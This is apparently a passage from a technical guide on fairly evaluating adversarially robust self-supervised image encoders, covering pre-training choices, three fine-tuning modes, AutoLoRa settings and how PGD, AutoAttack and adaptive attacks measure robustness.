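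1. For each batch of training images, it computes the gradient of the ACL loss, which gives the direction in which that batch would move the weights.
2. It computes the gradient that would most directly reduce the movement of the validation embeddings.
3. It adds the batch whose gradient agrees best with the validation gradient, updates a temporary copy of the encoder and repeats from step 2.

In the CIFAR experiments, training began with 100 epochs on all the images, and RCS then chose a new subset every 20 epochs. Pre-training became about four times faster, and a fifth of the images was enough to keep almost all the robust accuracy.

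On ImageNet, RCS reduced the time to 111.8 hours. A random subset took 94.3 hours but produced a less robust encoder, with 15.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 22.45% for RCS. Without a run on the full dataset, it is unclear how much selecting a subset with RCS reduced robustness.

### Architecture, size and resolution

A new method can lead on one architecture and not on another, so a paper that tests only one can give a misleading picture of the method. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, DAQ-SDP has a robust accuracy of 49.22% and DeACL has 47.99%. With a ResNet-18, the figures are 45.12% and 45.31%, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs and is best read as a tie. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the ResNet-18 is too small to learn from the extra altered images.

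Encoders with the same architecture name can also differ. The robust DINO and DINOv2 encoders are both ViT-B transformers, but DINO uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and DINOv2 uses 14 by 14. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore divided into 196 patches for DINO and 256 for DINOv2. A table should give the patch size and the number of parameters.

Encoders that differ in size often differ in training data too. In the NIGHTS test, the large CLIP encoder, a ViT-L/14, scored 81.7% on unattacked images, while the smaller ViT-B/32 scored 85.1%. Different developers pre-trained the two on different images, so the result does not show that larger encoders are worse at judging similarity.

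Any table of results should list image resolution, because "pre-trained on ImageNet" can mean full-sized photographs or, as in the RCS experiments, 32-by-32-pixel versions. Higher resolution also forces other changes. In the AIR paper, Xu and colleagues trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels. Because memory was limited, they used batches of 256 images for a ResNet-18 but 128 for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 was still more robust, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture because the batch sizes differed.

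### Pre-training data

AdvCL's lead over ACL may depend on outside data. AdvCL gets its cluster labels from an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, while ACL uses only CIFAR-10. When Luo and colleagues replaced that encoder with one trained only on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's robust accuracy fell from 42.57% to 37.46%, just below ACL's 37.62%.

Fan and colleagues had made almost the same substitution and found almost no effect. Accuracy under PGD was 50.12% with ImageNet and 50.10% with CIFAR-10. The attacks differ, but that probably doesn't fully explain the different results. Standard accuracy was only 73.23% in the rerun by Luo and colleagues, while Fan and colleagues got 80.34% with labels from a CIFAR-10 encoder and 77.73% with no cluster labels. Something besides the missing ImageNet data seems to have weakened the rerun, so it is poor evidence that AdvCL's lead comes from ImageNet.

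Testers who use public encoders usually can't hold the training data fixed. DINO was trained on ImageNet and DINOv2 on a much larger collection, so even between models of the same size, a difference in robustness could come from the data or the training method. The comparison can help someone choose an encoder to download, but it can't establish which training method is better.

### Training length, settings and attack budget

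Training encoders for the same number of epochs does not guarantee a fair comparison. ACL uses 1,000 adversarial epochs, while Zhang, Tang and Cao ran DeACL for 1,000 ordinary epochs followed by 100 adversarial ones. The best stopping point also varies by method. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, supervised adversarial training began to overfit after about 100 epochs and eventually lost 12 points of robust accuracy, whereas DynACL was still improving at 2,000. Comparing final encoders would therefore favour DynACL more than comparing each method's best encoder. The table should list ordinary and adversarial epochs separately and state how the testers chose which version of each encoder to test.

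Minor training settings can matter as much as the method. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, is typically much lower in self-supervised learning than in adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that DeACL's second stage reached 34.77% robust accuracy with the weight decay that ACL and RoCL use, and 45.31% with the best value they tried. They acknowledge that tuning weight decay might improve the older methods too.

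DeACL is one way to compare self-supervised methods under nearly equal conditions, since its second stage can stay the same while the teacher changes. Robust accuracy was 46.29% with MoCo v2 (another contrastive method) as the teacher, 45.31% with SimCLR and 41.31% with Barlow Twins. Zhang and colleagues use this test to question an earlier claim that adversarial training works much better with MoCo than with SimCLR. They think most of that gain came from differences in settings.

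The attack budget during pre-training should match across encoders, or at least appear in the table. Methods in the ACL family usually train with 8/255, while the robust DINO encoders were trained with 4/255. Testing both at 8/255 would subject the DINO encoders to perturbations up to twice as large as those used in their training, so a low score could reflect the budget rather than the method.

### Post-processing and the choice of checkpoint

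The post-processing stage, marked "++", is easy to overlook and can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, DynACL with AIR scores 45.17% and plain DynACL scores 45.05%. With post-processing on both, AIR still leads, with 46.99% against 46.46%. But a table that compares DynACL++ with the AIR version without post-processing puts DynACL ahead by 1.29 points. Post-processing also raised the original ACL from 37.62% to 43.24%.

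A well-known result also depends on post-processing. Luo and colleagues announced that self-supervised adversarial training had beaten plain supervised adversarial training for the first time, by 46.46% to 46.23%, but without post-processing DynACL reaches only 45.04%. On STL-10, however, post-processing lowered DynACL's robust accuracy from 45.64% to 41.84% when the testers then trained the whole network on attacked images.

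Finally, the same method name can refer to different encoders. For ACL with a ResNet-18 and a linear head trained on ordinary images, the AdvCL paper reports a robust accuracy of 39.13% on CIFAR-10, the DynACL paper reports 37.62% and the AIR paper reports 37.39%. These differences are larger than many of the gains reported for new methods.

Downloading the official weights removes only some of this variation. The AIR comparison used DynACL's published CIFAR-10 weights and official fine-tuning code. It matched DynACL's reported robust accuracy almost exactly, but got a standard accuracy of 75.39%, compared with 77.41% in the original paper. AIR's gain in standard accuracy is 2.69 points over the rerun result but only 0.67 over the original one. A fair comparison should link to the exact weights file for each encoder and rerun every encoder with the same code, instead of copying some scores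 from earlier papers.

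## Attaching and training the classifier

Once the encoder files are fixed, the tester attaches a new head to each encoder and trains it on labelled images. RobustSSL reports results for three ways of doing this in separate tables. In all three, the head starts with random weights, and the tester later attacks the encoder and head together.

### The three training modes

In standard linear fine-tuning (SLF), the tester freezes the encoder and trains a linear head on ordinary images. A ResNet-18 returns 512 numbers per image, so a ten-class head has only 5,130 parameters. If the tester doesn't crop or flip the images differently in each epoch, the encoder needs to process each image only once. SLF tests whether someone who downloads the encoder and trains a head without thinking about attackers ends up with a robust system.

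Adversarial linear fine-tuning (ALF) also freezes the encoder but trains the head on attacked images. The attack targets the encoder and head together, so the tester has to compute gradients through the encoder and repeat the attack as the head changes. With ten attack steps, each update to the same 5,130 weights takes 11 forward and 10 backward passes through the encoder. ALF tests whether the embedding contains robust information that a linear head trained on attacked images can use.

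Adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) trains the encoder and the head together on attacked images. It needs only one more backward pass per update than ALF, so the two take about the same amount of compute. AFF evaluates the original encoder only as a starting point for this training.

In the AIR paper, Xu and colleagues trained for 25 epochs in each mode, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for ALF and AFF. They repeated each run three times and reported the median. For linear heads, the learning rate started at 0.01 on CIFAR-10, 0.05 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on STL-10. Their appendix gives the momentum as 0.0002, which looks more like a value for weight decay, so the code is a safer source of settings for anyone repeating the experiment.

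### What the modes show about an encoder

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for two of the methods in the AIR paper: ACL, which alters images strongly throughout pre-training, and DynACL, which gradually weakens the alterations.

| Pre-training images | Downstream task | Method | SLF | ALF | AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | ACL | 37.39% | 40.61% | 49.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 45.05% | 45.65% | 50.52% |
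| STL-10 | STL-10 | ACL | 35.80% | 38.10% | 43.21% |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | DynACL | 46.49% | 47.69% | 45.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ACL | 18.72% | 26.92% | 44.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 25.23% | 28.92% | 47.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ACL | 25.41% | 27.17% | 32.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | DynACL | 28.52% | 29.13% | 35.25% |

With CIFAR-10 for both stages, DynACL leads ACL by 7.66 points under SLF, 5.04 under ALF and 1.10 under AFF. Training the linear heads on attacked images (ALF) removes about a third of the SLF gap, so that third came from the ordinary head relying on fragile parts of ACL's embedding. The other 5.04 points remain, so ACL's embedding seems to hold less robust information, at least in a form that a linear head can use.

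AFF closes most of the remaining gap because it retrains the encoder with labels. Luo and colleagues got 46.23% on CIFAR-10 from plain supervised adversarial training without pre-training. If the settings are comparable, pre-training adds only three or four points to the AFF scores. There is therefore a strong reason to prefer DynACL when freezing the encoder, but only a weak one when retraining everything on attacked images.

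On STL-10, DynACL is less robust after AFF than with either kind of linear head, although its standard accuracy rises from 67.65% under ALF to 72.14% under AFF. A shortage of labels may be the cause. STL-10 has 100,000 unlabelled images for pre-training but only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. DynACL's encoder may have learned robust features from the large set and partly lost them while fitting the small one. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. ACL started from a much lower level and still gained from AFF.

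A shortage of labels doesn't always hurt this much. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier using labels for only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, used it to label the rest, and then ran AFF on all the images. ACL reached 45.63% robust accuracy and DynACL 45.78%.

The ranking of pretraining methods can also reverse depending on how the classifier is trained. With CIFAR-100 used for both pretraining and fine-tuning, DynACL scores higher than ACL with the AIR penalty under standard linear fine-tuning (SLF), at 19.31% to 16.14%, but lower under adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF), at 24.70% to 25.27%.

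Post-processing makes DynACL more robust on CIFAR-10 under SLF but slightly lowers its score under AFF, from 50.52% to 50.31%. Post-processing already includes full adversarial training, so its benefits probably overlap with those of AFF.

### Same-dataset and cross-dataset transfer

In a same-dataset test, the encoder learned from the downstream task's training images, but without their labels. In a cross-dataset test, it learned from a different dataset. Cross-dataset results are more relevant to developers who download an encoder, because they usually apply it to a dataset it didn't learn from.

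Pre-training on a different dataset from the one used for evaluation can greatly lower robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a DynACL encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 loses 19.82 points under SLF but only 3.12 under AFF, since full fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled images can make up for most of the mismatch. STL-10 has fewer labels to correct it with, and an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 instead of STL-10 loses 17.97 points there under SLF and still loses 10.39 under AFF.

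The term "cross-dataset" covers both easy and hard cases. CIFAR-10 shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10 but none with CIFAR-100. It is better to list results for each pair separately, because an average over several pairs can hide this difference.

Results for transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 also show that rankings under ALF don't always fall between those under SLF and AFF. ACL with AIR comes first of four methods under ALF, with 13.30%, ahead of DynACL with AIR at 12.70%. It is second under SLF, practically tied with plain DynACL, and third under AFF, so a table with only SLF and AFF would leave out its highest placement.

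### Learning rates and loss weights

Much published work on AFF trains on ordinary and attacked images together. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2024), in *AutoLoRa*, write the usual loss as

loss = CE(ordinary image, label) + β · KL(attacked image, ordinary image)

CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the system gives the correct class a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when an attack alters the image. β sets the weight of the KL term.

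TWINS, a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues, computes this loss twice with the same network weights. One copy of the network keeps the batch-normalisation statistics from pre-training, and the other updates them on the downstream images. TWINS then adds the two losses, multiplying the second by another weight, γ. Liu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each dataset. They chose starting learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01, and a γ of 1 for every dataset except a collection of bird photographs, where it was 3.

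The following results show why the search was necessary. In the AutoLoRa paper, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with three starting learning rates and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The encoder had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with labels, so it isn't self-supervised, but the fine-tuning procedure is the same.

| Starting learning rate | Usual loss | TWINS | AutoLoRa without its automatic learning rate |
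|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 24.07% | 23.51% | 27.51% |
| 0.01 | 20.96% | 25.45% | 27.21% |
| 0.03 | 18.29% | 1.00% | 27.33% |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual loss performs slightly better than TWINS. At 0.01 it performs much worse, and at 0.03 TWINS performs at the level of random guessing among 100 classes. A tester who used the same learning rate for both methods could therefore rank either one first, depending on the rate.

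Two encoders can need different learning rates even when they are fine-tuned the same way, so a shared rate may suit one much better than the other. It is fairer to search for each encoder's best settings separately, using the same candidate settings, validation images and number of runs.

Xu and colleagues trace the instability to conflicting gradients. On several datasets, the weight change that most reduced the loss on ordinary images partly opposed the one that most reduced the adversarial term. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was negative throughout training on a set of texture photographs. TWINS had less conflict than the usual loss and somewhat better robustness, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

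### How AutoLoRa chooses the settings

AutoLoRa sends ordinary images through a side branch that uses the encoder's weights plus a small trainable correction. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, a technique known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. The loss has three terms:

AutoLoRa loss = λ₁ · CE(branch on ordinary image, label) + (1 − λ₁) · CE(encoder on attacked image, label) + λ₂ · KL(encoder on attacked image, branch on ordinary image)

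Only the last two terms change the encoder. The branch acts as a teacher, because the KL term pulls the encoder's predictions for an attacked image towards the branch's predictions for the same image without the attack. After training, the tester discards the branch.

The weights depend on A, the branch's accuracy on ordinary training images, with λ₁ = 1 − A and λ₂ = 6A. As A rises from 20% to 90%, the weights of the three terms change from 0.8, 0.2 and 1.2 to 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. Training therefore starts mostly with the ordinary task and moves towards robustness as the branch improves.

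AutoLoRa starts with a learning rate of 0.01. In a 60-epoch run, it checks robust accuracy every four epochs on a validation set made from 5% of the training images. It halves the rate if accuracy has risen in too few of those epochs, or if neither the rate nor the best accuracy has changed since the previous check. After halving the rate, it continues from the best version of the network so far. The printed formula for the first condition mistakenly counts decreases in accuracy instead of increases. It would halve the rate even if accuracy improved in every epoch, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the code.

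With AutoLoRa, the reported similarity between gradients is about 0.7 or higher on the texture photographs. This doesn't establish that the earlier conflict has disappeared, because the figure compares the two terms that both involve attacked images, while the earlier one compared a term for ordinary images with an adversarial term. The stable results in the table above are better evidence that the branch helps.

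The preprint of *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) had "parameter-free" in its subtitle, but the conference version dropped the term. The method still has settings to choose, although the defaults may work well on many datasets. For instance, AutoLoRa can raise A to a power before computing the weights, and changing that power from 1 to 5 cut accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 from 32.71% to 20.21%.

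The automatic settings can change how large an encoder's lead looks. In the AIR paper, Xu and colleagues transferred encoders from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. Under SLF with ordinary tuning, DynACL with AIR scored 29.88% and plain DynACL 28.52%, a lead of 1.36 points. With AutoLoRa, the same encoders scored 29.75% and 29.68%, a lead of 0.07 points, or about six of STL-10's 8,000 test images. Most of AIR's apparent advantage here came from fine-tuning settings that suited its encoder better than the plain DynACL one.

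AIR leads in all six STL-10 comparisons that use AutoLoRa, but by at most 0.36 points. Standard accuracy is less consistent. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-100, AIR leads by 2.85 points under ALF with ordinary tuning but trails by 2.72 points with AutoLoRa.

The October 2023 version of the AIR paper also reports robustness gains from AutoLoRa that don't match its own accuracies for the SLF comparison above. It lists gains of 0.51 points for DynACL and 0.11 for DynACL with AIR, but the accuracies give a gain of 1.16 and a loss of 0.13. It is safer to calculate the differences from the accuracies, after checking those against the published proceedings.

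### Choosing when to stop

Each epoch produces a slightly different network, called a checkpoint, and the tester has to decide which one to score. The choice matters because robustness can change quickly. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li et al., 2025) measured robustness continuously and found that it rose along with accuracy, peaked within about the first three epochs, and then declined as fine-tuning continued.

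In the AutoLoRa paper, Xu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on attacked test images and reported that checkpoint's test scores. They used a validation set to control the learning rate, but not to choose the checkpoint. Picking the best of many test results makes the reported figure too high, because some checkpoints do well partly by luck.

Even if every method reports its best checkpoint, the comparison still favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Suppose two methods both average 27% over their last 20 epochs, but their scores fluctuate randomly with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 points. Their best checkpoints would score about 27.9% and 27.2%. AutoLoRa's leads over TWINS under AutoAttack range from 0.27 to 3.03 points, so this effect could explain some of the smaller leads but not the largest.

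A better procedure is to choose the checkpoint by its accuracy on attacked validation images and use the test images only once, at the end. Another is to always score the final epoch. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* after finding that overfitting hardly reduced adversarial accuracy in their runs.

### Encoders that were never robust

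AFF can fail badly when it starts from an encoder pre-trained without attacks, as most public encoders are. In the AutoLoRa paper, Xu and colleagues compared ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained with different attack budgets. On the texture dataset, fine-tuning with the usual loss gave 7.23% accuracy under PGD when pre-training involved no attacks, and 23.62% when it used a budget of only 1/255. AutoLoRa raised the 7.23% to just 9.63%.

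The results look different on CIFAR-100. Without robust pre-training, the usual loss gave 13.33%, but TWINS gave 26.24% and AutoLoRa 27.21%. This may be because CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, while the texture dataset has 2,760.

Ngnawé and colleagues studied the problem with six ordinary encoders and five small datasets. Four of the encoders were trained on labels and two, from the CLIP family, on captions. When every epoch used the full attack budget, the systems were slow to learn the task. With Swin, a vision transformer, and a budget of 4/255, validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 of 50 on everyday objects, around epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft types. Final accuracy on ordinary images was worse when the delay was longer.

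Their remedy is to raise the perturbation budget gradually. Training uses ordinary images for the first 12 epochs, increases the budget steadily until epoch 37, and uses the full budget for the remaining epochs. On the car dataset, this completely changes the encoders' ranking. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step attack with a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Full budget throughout | Gradual budget |
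|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ConvNeXt | 1.60% | 74.10% |
| CLIP-ViT | 3.00% | 58.60% |
| ConvNeXt | 43.20% | 57.70% |
| Swin | 29.70% | 43.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.90% | 19.30% |
| ViT | 4.90% | 19.10% |

Increasing the attack budget gradually during training moves CLIP-ConvNeXt from last place to first. Its last-place score of 1.60% reflects a failure of the training procedure, and reporting it without comment would mislead anyone choosing an encoder. However, a gradual increase doesn't always improve robustness. At a budget of 4/255, training with the full budget throughout gave higher accuracy under attack in 9 of the 30 combinations of encoder and dataset, although accuracy on ordinary images was always lower.

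The gradual budget can also make encoders that are already robust less so. On the aircraft dataset, it raises the ordinary Swin's accuracy under attack from 4.80% to 32.00% but lowers a robust Swin's from 56.50% to 49.90%, so the gap between them shrinks from 51.7 points to 17.9. Neither schedule suits both kinds of encoder, so a comparison that includes both kinds should try both schedules and choose between them on validation images.

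Another option is to start fine-tuning from a better head. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024), Hua and colleagues first train the head as in ALF, then fine-tune. They report average gains of 3.88% in standard accuracy and 2.44% in robust accuracy over earlier methods, including TWINS and AutoLoRa. But this relies on a robust encoder. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, Hua's team found that adversarial training of a linear head fails dramatically on a non-robust encoder.

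### What to report for each mode

A results table should give standard and robust accuracy side by side, name the pre-training and downstream datasets, and show the spread over repeated runs. It should also list the settings that the testers tried for each encoder, along with the ones they chose. Beyond that, the modes need different details:

- For SLF, report the head's learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, and any cropping or flipping of the training images. If the encoder has separate normalisation parameters for ordinary and attacked images, state which set was active.
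- For ALF, add the training attack's budget, number of steps and step size. Include the SLF score for the same encoder, since the difference shows how much the head's training contributed.
- For AFF, also give the loss and its weights, any schedule for the budget, the number of labelled images, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint. Include the standard accuracy after ordinary full fine-tuning, so that readers can spot a failed run, and the result for the same architecture trained adversarially from random weights. Without that last figure, nobody can tell how much the pre-trained encoder helped.

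## Attacking the classifier

Once the head is ready, the tester attacks the encoder and head as a single classifier. The score depends on what the tester allows the attacker to do and on how well the attack searches within those limits. A poor search makes every encoder look more robust than it is, and some more than others.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers it part of the defence, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness that doesn't specify which attacks it covers.

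In most encoder benchmarks, testers assume the attacker wants any wrong label, because that is easier to get than the particular wrong label some attackers need.

The attacker also knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, which researchers call a white-box setting. This is partly realistic for a public encoder, since anyone can download its weights. The head may be private, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on that. They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system, as with fresh random numbers.

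Finally, the change to the image must stay within a budget ε under a stated norm, usually ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The same ℓ∞ budget allows a larger total change in a larger image. At 8/255, changing every colour value by the full budget gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Scores at 8/255 are therefore hard to compare across resolutions.

### Projected gradient descent

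Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. Each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

L is the classifier's loss for the image xₜ and its correct label y. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. Π then clips the result so that no value is more than ε from the original or outside the valid brightness range.

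In an invented example, a classifier takes three pixel values and computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.25. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. A cat image with the values (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) has a score of 0.15. The attack has a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02.

1. The loss rises when the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are (−, +, −). The first step gives (0.48, 0.42, 0.58), with a score of 0.03. The answer is still "cat".
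2. The signs are the same, and the second step gives (0.46, 0.44, 0.56). Each value is now 0.04 from the original, so clipping moves it back to (0.47, 0.43, 0.57). The score is −0.03 and the answer is "dog".

A single step of 0.03 would have reached the same image, because a linear classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a neural network, the signs vary with the image, so the attack needs many smaller steps and can end at a poor local optimum.

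Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was nearly right for their own CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy AutoAttack later lowered only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but PGD missed far more adversarial examples on many other classifiers.

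### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many of these failures on PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. They designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each classifier. They tested it on 49 classifiers from published defences and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

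The first part, Auto-PGD (APGD), keeps cross-entropy but adjusts its own step size. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range at a pixel. APGD checks the loss at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check did not change the step size and the highest loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. AutoLoRa's learning-rate rule follows the same pattern.

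The second part is APGD with a different loss, which fixes a problem with cross-entropy. Suppose someone multiplies the toy classifier's weights and its constant by 1,000. Every image gets the same label as before, but the cat's score is now 150 and its probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then leaves the image unchanged, and the classifier looks robust. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

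DLR loss = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the classifier's raw output for the correct class, max z_i is the highest output for any wrong class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest outputs overall. If the outputs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every output by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every output also leaves the loss unchanged.

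AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at one wrong class t at a time:

Targeted DLR loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest outputs, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Its loss formula uses the fourth-highest output, so tasks with only two or three classes need a different loss.

The choice of loss matters more than the step-size rule. With cross-entropy loss, accuracy averaged over 43 classifiers was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD attack and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

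The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes it as a geometric method. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class with a flat surface, moves towards that surface and repeats. The toy classifier's boundary is flat, so the smallest change is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.15/6 = 0.025. This is within the budget of 0.03, so the attack succeeds. AutoAttack also runs FAB against nine target classes.

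The fourth part of AutoAttack uses no gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and each change is as large as the perturbation budget allows (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image.

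### Why an image must survive all four

Because an attacker needs only one change that works, an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly before the attacks and after each of the four. The quick-start guide to *RobustBench* gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and only the two APGD attacks. The classifier labelled 46 images correctly before the attacks. APGD with cross-entropy made it mislabel 19 of them, and APGD with the DLR loss made it mislabel one of the remaining 27. Robust accuracy was therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%.

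The same classifier scores 59.53% on the full test set under all four attacks. This is higher than its score on the weaker 50-image test because a sample that small has a standard error of about 7 points. Fifty images are enough to check that the code runs, but too few to rank encoders.

The table shows why AutoAttack needs different kinds of attack. It lists the CIFAR-10 accuracy of five of the classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, each named after the researchers who built it.

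| Classifier | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon (2019) | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Atzmon (2019) | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao (2020) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

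Pang's classifier ranks first when only the cross-entropy attack is used, but last when all four attacks are used. FAB didn't fool Xiao's classifier on any image, while Square was the strongest attack on it. Wang and Zhang's classifier scores 1.84 points lower under the combined attacks than under the strongest single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

If every attack fails on an image, the test spends 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries on it. Fragile encoders take much less computation to test, because the first attack succeeds on most images and the later attacks can skip those.

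### Signs of a weak attack

A classifier has masked gradients if damaging changes exist within the budget but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this problem in seven of nine defences from a single conference, and broke six of them completely and the other partly. The causes were unusable gradients, randomness and long loops of computation, all of which the entry conditions of *RobustBench* are meant to exclude.

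Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One large step fools the classifier more often than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients work better than attacks with it.
- Some accuracy remains even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising the budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

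*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports results for a classifier without these signs of obfuscated gradients. Its accuracy fell to 43.65% after 20 PGD steps, compared with 76.31% after one step and 59.17% on adversarial images made against a different network. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 lowered accuracy from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%. Random sampling found no adversarial examples, but that check used only 100 points per image, and Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

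Comparing PGD with AutoAttack also helps show whether PGD worked. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual gap at about one point for a 40-step PGD attack with a well-chosen loss. A gap of 20 or 30 points means that PGD failed. The Square column can also reveal a problem, as it does for Xiao's classifier, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch which values are kept and make the output jump. A narrow win for Square is weaker evidence of a problem. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Square was the best single attack on eight of nine classifiers, often by only a point or two, and tied for best on the ninth.

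A defence can pass these checks and still be vulnerable. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that its classifier shows the normal pattern, with iterative attacks beating one-step attacks and white-box attacks beating black-box ones. The paper reported a robust accuracy of 32.32%, but Croce and Hein later measured it at 0.28%. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs, but is still vulnerable once the attacker averages over the noise.

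The signs can also miss a problem in a network with no randomness. The loss that an attack tries to raise combines the output for the correct class with the outputs for wrong classes. The gradient of one part can outweigh that of the other and send the attack in a poor direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found this in four defences that passed all five checks. Classifiers from the same four defences lost between 23 and 40 points when Croce and Hein attacked them with AutoAttack.

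### When the defence needs its own attack

An ordinary encoder with a linear head seldom needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is tailored to a specific defence. The encoder and head are both differentiable and deterministic, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test unless the results look suspicious.

Unusual components around the encoder can make a standard gradient attack unreliable. Some recent defences for public encoders alter the image first, for instance by dithering it, or combine several encoders. A nearest-neighbour classifier that simply counts votes also causes difficulty, because a slight change to the image usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Systems that reject suspicious images need an attack that both gets past the detector and changes the label.

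Two techniques cover many of these cases. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient but leaves the image nearly unchanged, the attacker runs it normally when computing the output and treats it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. If the classifier is randomized, the attacker computes the gradient many times and follows the average. Croce and Hein used 20 repetitions.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how much an adaptive attack can add. The defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and classifies them from several layers of one network. A function called CrossMax then adjusts the scores and takes, for each class, the third-highest score across the layers. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy. The adaptive attack lowered it in stages:

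- PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%.
- Preparing the images against a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax left 32.6%.
- Averaging the gradient over the random noise left 27.5%.
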